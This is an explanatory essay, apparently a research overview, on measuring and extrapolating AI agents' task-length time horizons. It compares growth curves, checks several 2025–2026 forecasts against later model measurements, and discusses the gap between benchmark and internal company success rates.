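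Growth can also keep speeding up without ever becoming infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of a monthly growth rate rising from 10% to 20% to 30%. If the rate kept rising by ten points a month, the total would still be finite on every date, as it is on Moss's quadratic curve. The paper also examines a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI. Each round of the loop takes time, so growth becomes infinite only if the length of the rounds shrinks towards zero fast enough. A few years of shortening doubling times would therefore be evidence of acceleration, but not of a hyperbola.

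A hyperbola can also fit a long record and still give bad predictions. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) cites a 1960 example in which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data. Their curve implied that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026.

The argument from infinite horizons depends on how a horizon is defined. METR uses the AI's absolute success rate, not a comparison with people, whose own success rate also falls as tasks get longer. An AI with any constant chance of a fatal mistake per hour will also fall below 50% on long enough tasks. One critic told the AI Futures Project that even a superintelligence's horizon might grow from ten years to 100 to 1,000 and always stay finite. The AI Futures Project agreed that exponential trends are much more common in general, but still favoured a faster than exponential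 curve for horizons.

The group's main reason is that people seem to have general skills for handling long projects, such as planning and noticing when a project has gone wrong. Someone who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year one. If AI systems acquire the same skills, later doublings should be easier than earlier ones. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, doubts that such skills let people do projects of any length. Leaving aside the effect of AI on AI research, Hilton thinks it is unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a faster-than-exponential fit to METR's horizons. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the group's case is mainly conceptual and that the existing data hardly distinguish exponential from faster-than-exponential growth.

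The forecasts in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) depend heavily on whether growth is steady, speeding up or levelling off. One parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. According to METR, changing this parameter can move the arrival of an AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to set it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes the same criticism and offers a model with eight parameters instead of 33. The AI Futures Project's model also includes factors other than the horizon trend. Its December 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier AI 2027 forecast, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

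Acceleration may come first in work that AI can check for itself. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that 50% horizons on such software work are already growing faster than exponentially. An agent that can run tests, improve the tests and try again can recover from most of its mistakes, so its success rate plausibly falls more slowly as tasks get longer. The argument doesn't apply to tasks where the agent can't recognise a bad result.

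### Horizons measured against people

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* avoids the problem with the 50% mark by changing the measure. It defines an AI's horizon as the longest task on which the AI is more reliable than METR's human contractors. On METR's curves, recent AIs do better than the contractors on short tasks, but their success falls faster with length, so the two curves cross. Writing a and b for the height and slope of the AI's curve, as before, and aₕ and bₕ for those of the human curve, the crossing point H is given by

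log₂(H) = (a − aₕ) / (b − bₕ)

GPT-5's ordinary 50% horizon was about 2.3 hours, but it was more reliable than the contractors on tasks of up to four and a half hours. This second horizon, the task length up to which an AI is more reliable than the contractors, doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary one. It becomes infinite once the AI's reliability curve is higher than the human one and no steeper, even if the AI still fails some tasks.

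The essay compared an exponential with a hyperbola, using a complexity penalty similar to BIC's. The hyperbola received 99% of the weight on the new measure, while the exponential was slightly ahead on METR's ordinary horizons, with 55%. These comparisons left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the author warns that the weights are sensitive to which models are included. If the hyperbola held, AI would surpass the contractors at every task length on 2 September 2026. Extending the trend in the slopes instead gave about 2029.

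Claude Opus 4.5's result then seemed to confirm the hyperbola. Its human-relative horizon was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, compared with 440 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The author cautions against taking the figure literally. The formula divides by the difference between the model's slope and the human slope, which was only 0.02 for Opus 4.5 (0.40 versus 0.38). If Opus 4.5 had the same 50% horizon but a slope of 0.42, its human-relative horizon would be about 16 years.

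The result depends just as much on how often people succeed. METR's curve implies that they succeed at 22% of 16-hour tasks, and METR thinks they had too little incentive to finish long tasks. If better-motivated people succeeded at 50%, Opus 4.5's horizon would be 36 minutes, slightly shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's. The predicted date for surpassing people would move less, to 28 December 2026, or to 16 April 2027 if people succeeded at 80%.

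A flatter curve does not always indicate progress. Opus 4.5's curve was flatter than its predecessors', but it also started slightly lower, and one commenter suspected that unexpected failures on easier tasks had produced the long horizon. METR showed that this can happen when it removed Opus 4.6's failures on easy tasks and the model's 50% horizon became shorter. The same commenter found no consistent trend in the slopes of earlier OpenAI models. The author replied that a regression on those models showed one (p ≈ 0.04), but conceded that the trend across all companies became statistically significant only with Opus 4.5. There is thus more reason to use a hyperbola for this measure than for METR's, but the data behind it are much less stable.

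### What would count against each curve

| Curve | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Steady exponential | Doubling times that keep getting shorter or longer over several generations of models, from more than one developer |
| Upward-bending quadratic or power law | A doubling time that stays the same for two or three years |
| Hyperbola | Doublings that stop getting shorter, or a finite horizon after the predicted date |
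| S-curve | Horizons far above the fitted ceiling without a new technology comparable to reasoning |
| Temporary burst | Doubling times still near four months after reinforcement learning has become a large share of training costs |

One year of data would rarely be enough to tell these growth rates apart. A horizon that doubles every 4.3 months, as in Moss's straight-line fit, grows about sevenfold in a year, while one that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold. The error in a single model's horizon can hide that twofold difference. After two years the difference is more than fourfold. Ge and colleagues' two-part curve and METR's exponential give similar projections until about July 2026, so results from earlier models could hardly have distinguished them.

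The S-curve and the temporary burst are also harder to refute than the others. Somebody who expects levelling off can attribute any further growth to another new technology, unless they specify in advance what would count as one. Testing the burst forecast requires knowing how much of their computation developers use for reinforcement learning, which they seldom disclose. Any curve can also appear wrong on METR's chart because the measurement is faulty, since TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours and the sharpest disagreements are about horizons of a month or more.

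## How the extrapolations have fared

Horizons soon grew faster than METR's seven-month trend. When METR published the trend in March 2025, the best model on the chart was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of about an hour. Growth at that pace would have produced a horizon of about three hours when Claude Opus 4.6 came out eleven months later, but METR measured 12 hours. The faster trend since 2024 came much closer, although the best evidence for it comes from two models with very uncertain horizons.

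### Five forecasts and four later models

The table compares the seven-month doubling time with a four-month one, the middle of the range that METR tentatively suggested in March 2025 for models since 2024. Both lines start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes on TH1.1. The next two rows convert a forecast for the end of 2026 into steady growth from the best model measured at the time of the forecast. The last row is the ceiling implied by the single S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted. The numbers in brackets are the measured horizon divided by the forecast one.

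| | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured horizon | 5.3 hours | about 6 hours | 12 hours | at least 16 hours |
| 95% interval | 2.8 to 12 | | 5 to 66 | 8.5 to 55 |
| Doubling every seven months | 2.4 hours (2.2) | 2.6 hours (2.3) | 3.1 hours (3.9) | 3.8 hours (at least 4.3) |
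| Doubling every four months | 4.7 hours (1.1) | 5.2 hours (1.2) | 7.2 hours (1.7) | 10.1 hours (at least 1.6) |
| Cotra, January 2026: 24 hours | | | 7.0 hours (1.7) | 8.8 hours (at least 1.8) |
| Cotra, February 2026: over 100 hours | | | | about 18 hours (at least 0.9) |
| Single S-curve, February 2026 | at most 4 hours (at least 1.3) | at most 4 hours (at least 1.5) | at most 4 hours (at least 3) | at most 4 hours (at least 4) |

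Lee gives the figure for GPT-5.2 and writes that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice as long. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the figures for Mythos Preview, which METR described as at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

For all three models with a confidence interval, the seven-month line is below the interval and the four-month line is inside it. If METR's human times were all too long or too short, this comparison would hardly change, because all the horizons would shift together.

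The choice of starting model matters more. OpenAI released o3 seven weeks after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its horizon on TH1.1 is twice as long, at 121 minutes. Starting from o3, the seven-month line predicts a horizon of 4.2 hours for Opus 4.5, and the four-month line predicts 7.1. The measured horizon of 5.3 hours is about equally far from both, and GPT-5.2's is about equally far from its own two predictions. So at the end of 2025, a forecaster who started from o3 had no reason to prefer the faster line.

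The next two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, were clearly closer to the four-month line. Starting from o3, the seven-month line gives 5.3 hours for Opus 4.6 and 6.4 for Mythos Preview, while the four-month line gives 10.8 and 15.3. The measured values were 12 hours and at least 16 hours. But both models are from Anthropic, and METR judged that the company's pace of improvement had picked up again after October 2025. Some of the four-month line's success may therefore come from a second speed-up at one company, which could not have been seen in the data from 2024.

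For forecasts of a few months to a year, trends fitted to recent models have been more accurate. But a trend through only the latest three or four models can still be unreliable. For example, a fit to only the models from o3 to Opus 4.5 would have given a doubling time of about five months and placed Opus 4.6 at under seven and a half hours.

### Cotra's two forecasts

On 14 January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra reasoned that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, so Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon would grow to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra then added a few hours because growth might have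 sped up.

That was a small allowance, since going from Opus 4.5's horizon to 24 hours by the end of 2026 requires one doubling about every six months. Even 40 hours requires only one every four and a half months. Two weeks after the forecast, METR published TH1.1, on which horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that pace, Opus 4.5's horizon would reach about 124 hours by the end of 2026. The forecast was cautious mainly because it weighted the years before 2024 so heavily.

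Anthropic released Opus 4.6 three weeks after Cotra made the forecast. Of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's suite estimated to take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra considered the 12-hour estimate of its time horizon too noisy to take literally, but found it implausible that after ten more months of such progress agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler from very clear specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra's new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours by the end of the year.

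TH1.1 can't show whether that guess was right. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite, and only five of its 228 tasks take people that long. According to Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate indirectly that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If so, Cotra's January median was too low, and models had not yet reached a 100-hour horizon in November. But Todd's figure is also an extrapolation, because he assumes that the relationship between index scores and horizons holds beyond the lengths METR has measured well.

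A single model raised the central guess more than fourfold in about a month, which shows how fast a forecast can change when it depends on the latest data point. Cotra kept the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2026 at 10%. Other forecasters had called that figure a bit high in January, but after Opus 4.6 it seemed about right to Cotra again. Full automation would require software engineering, research judgement and creativity, and METR's horizon provides little evidence about the last two.

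### The levelling-off that hasn't appeared

The single S-curve has done worst. It levels off at three to four hours, but the intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both start above four. Part of the error comes from the change of suite, because Ge and colleagues fitted the curve to TH1, on which horizons were often shorter. The change raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, the largest increase for a recent model. Raising the curve's ceiling by the same percentage gives about six hours, which is inside the interval for Opus 4.6 but below the one for Mythos Preview.

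Their two-part curve is harder to evaluate. Its predicted slowdown doesn't start until June 2026, so only models from the second half of that year can test it.

So far those models show no slowdown. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's November update still found exponential improvement in some abilities. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's score on its internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch AI's estimate.

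Naam's rule of thumb is that, among the models METR has measured, about five ECI points went with one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points a year means one every 3.7 months. The two rates cover different periods and different versions of the index, so the gap between them is weak evidence of further acceleration. Both are well above the seven-month trend, which would need fewer than nine points a year.

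The forum essay predicted that reinforcement learning would run out of easy gains and that progress would return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. That prediction has not failed yet, and it has another year to come true.

### Whether anyone saw the change coming

METR published its chart in March 2025, six months after o1-preview, so nobody could have used it to predict the arrival of reasoning models. METR also tentatively suggested a faster trend, based on models that already existed, which turned out to be a good forecast for 2025.

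Some forecasters expected growth to speed up. In March 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling after Claude 3.7 Sonnet took seven months, the forecast for Opus 4.6 is 3.2 hours, against 3.1 with a constant seven-month doubling time, because a gradual speed-up makes little difference within a year. If the first doubling took four months, the forecasts are 9.1 hours for Opus 4.6 and 14.6 for Mythos Preview, which are closer to the measured values than the forecasts from a constant four-month doubling time. Over this period, the starting pace affected the forecasts far more than the speed-up did.

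In the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo's group predicted that AI would speed up AI research, and METR now thinks this explains most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. But the scenario's timeline was too fast. Naam describes a chart from it in which AI systems would by now complete software tasks that take people months, while even Todd's figure of 30 to 40 hours is less than a quarter of a working month.

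In December 2025, the group pushed back its forecast for fully automated coding, about when growth at Anthropic started to speed up. AI was probably not the only cause of the speedup. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. So the mechanism predicted in the original scenario may well be real, but the predicted date and size were wrong.

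### A new suite in November 2026

METR had to replace its tasks because models were solving too many of them. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used to measure the original horizons took contractors eight hours or less. The update by Kinniment and colleagues, published on 20 November, covers public models and abilities that matter for AI research. The new suite, TH2, adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as tasks that are more open-ended.

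Changing the suite can create a step in the trend even if the models improve steadily. If every model's horizon is 1.5 times as long on a new suite as on the old one, a chart that switches from the old suite to the new one will jump by 0.58 of a doubling at the switch. With a four-month doubling time, this would look like more than two months of sudden progress.

METR can run some models on both the old and new task suites to see how their measured horizons differ. If the ratio between the two horizons is the same for every model, METR can divide it out. The ratio varied a lot the last time the suite changed, when GPT-4's horizon fell and GPT-5's rose. When the ratio is higher for more capable models, as it was then, the new suite also makes the trend steeper, and a single correction factor can't fix that.

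Open-ended tasks could instead make growth appear to slow when models reach them. If these tasks are mostly among the longest and AI systems find them harder than well-specified tasks of the same length, the newest models will have shorter horizons than they would on an all-software suite. The measured slowdown would be correct for the new suite's mix of work, but it wouldn't mean that progress on the old kind of task had slowed.

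Very long tasks raise another problem, because people rarely do them as one piece of work. Cotra points out that debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, while a project of several months usually consists of parts that take a few weeks each. Agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on much larger projects, with some dividing up the work and others doing the parts. Cotra doubts this would fully work, since splitting up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

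METR's Tom Cunningham has suggested measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need to finish it. Team time and solo time have been similar for tasks of up to about 20 hours, but they could differ greatly for longer ones. If a hypothetical project would take one person 2,000 hours and a team 150 hours, the two measures differ by 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. A horizon measured in solo time might therefore rise sharply once agents can manage the parts of such projects, while one measured in team time continued on its previous trend.

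### Work that is hard to check

The November update also tested judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Even so, the design results have improved. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Apparently a design can clear METR's bar without being one METR would want to use. Two ratings a year apart are also not enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

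One plausible reason for the weakness is that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing, and even then people may disagree. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

A forecast in the table can be right about METR's time horizon and still be wrong about when AI will automate research, if research depends on abilities that the horizon doesn't measure.

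### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

In September 2026, OpenAI reached its goal of building what it had called an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. That month the company also published its agents' success rates by task length for January to July, which Naam calls the first such data from inside an AI company. A November update changed the method and extended the series to October.

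The rates may seem low for an "intern" because they count only tasks that agents complete on their own. Even in October, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

Naam puts the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, at about 16 minutes for OpenAI. For Google it is about nine minutes, based on a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. Naam's estimates from ECI scores are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

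Much of this gap comes from differences in what METR and the companies measure.

| | METR's suite | OpenAI's internal data |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed set of self-contained, clearly specified tasks | Whatever researchers give their agents |
| Human time | Mostly timed, with contractors new to the task | Estimated |
| Success | Mostly scored by a program | Estimated |

Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates describe people who already know the project, dividing the gaps by ten reduces them to about threefold and fourfold. At one doubling every four months, performance on real work would then trail the benchmark by seven or eight months. The lag could be considerably longer, because ten is the upper end of the range.

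Broken tasks account for some of the rest. When METR made TH1.1, it removed or corrected tasks with confusing descriptions or faulty scoring. Researchers at a company sometimes give an agent ambiguous or impossible requests, and the agent's tools sometimes fail. Naam's 16-minute figure already allows for this and is higher than the figure OpenAI reports. METR has also found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic tests do.

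Naam's other claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend. This is harder to establish. Fitting METR's kind of logistic curve to just the two published success rates for March and the two for October gives a rough idea of why:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
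| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| Length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The length at 50% success doubled in about five months, while the length at 80% would take about 19 months to double. The second number is very sensitive to small changes in the results, because it depends on extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to a quarter of an hour. If agents had succeeded at 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the length at 80% would be 28 minutes, even though their results would be worse. If the curve is given the same slope in both months, both lengths double about every three and a half months, as fast as the recent benchmark trend.

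OpenAI's data are therefore good evidence that agents are much less reliable on real research than on METR's tasks, but only weak evidence that they are improving more slowly. Naam looks at a shorter period and adjusts the data, so the calculation above does not rule out the slower growth.

Changes in the mix of tasks complicate either reading. OpenAI warns that employees may have changed what they delegate as the models improved, and Help Net Security reports that researchers gave agents more complex and longer-running work between January and August. If the tasks within each length group also became harder, the success rates understate the improvement. Researchers may also have learned which requests tend to fail and stopped making them, which would raise the rates even if the models had not improved. METR's fixed suite avoids this problem, and a company could avoid it by giving each new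 model the same sample of old requests.

Evidence from outside the AI companies supports the point about reliability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest ECI scores.
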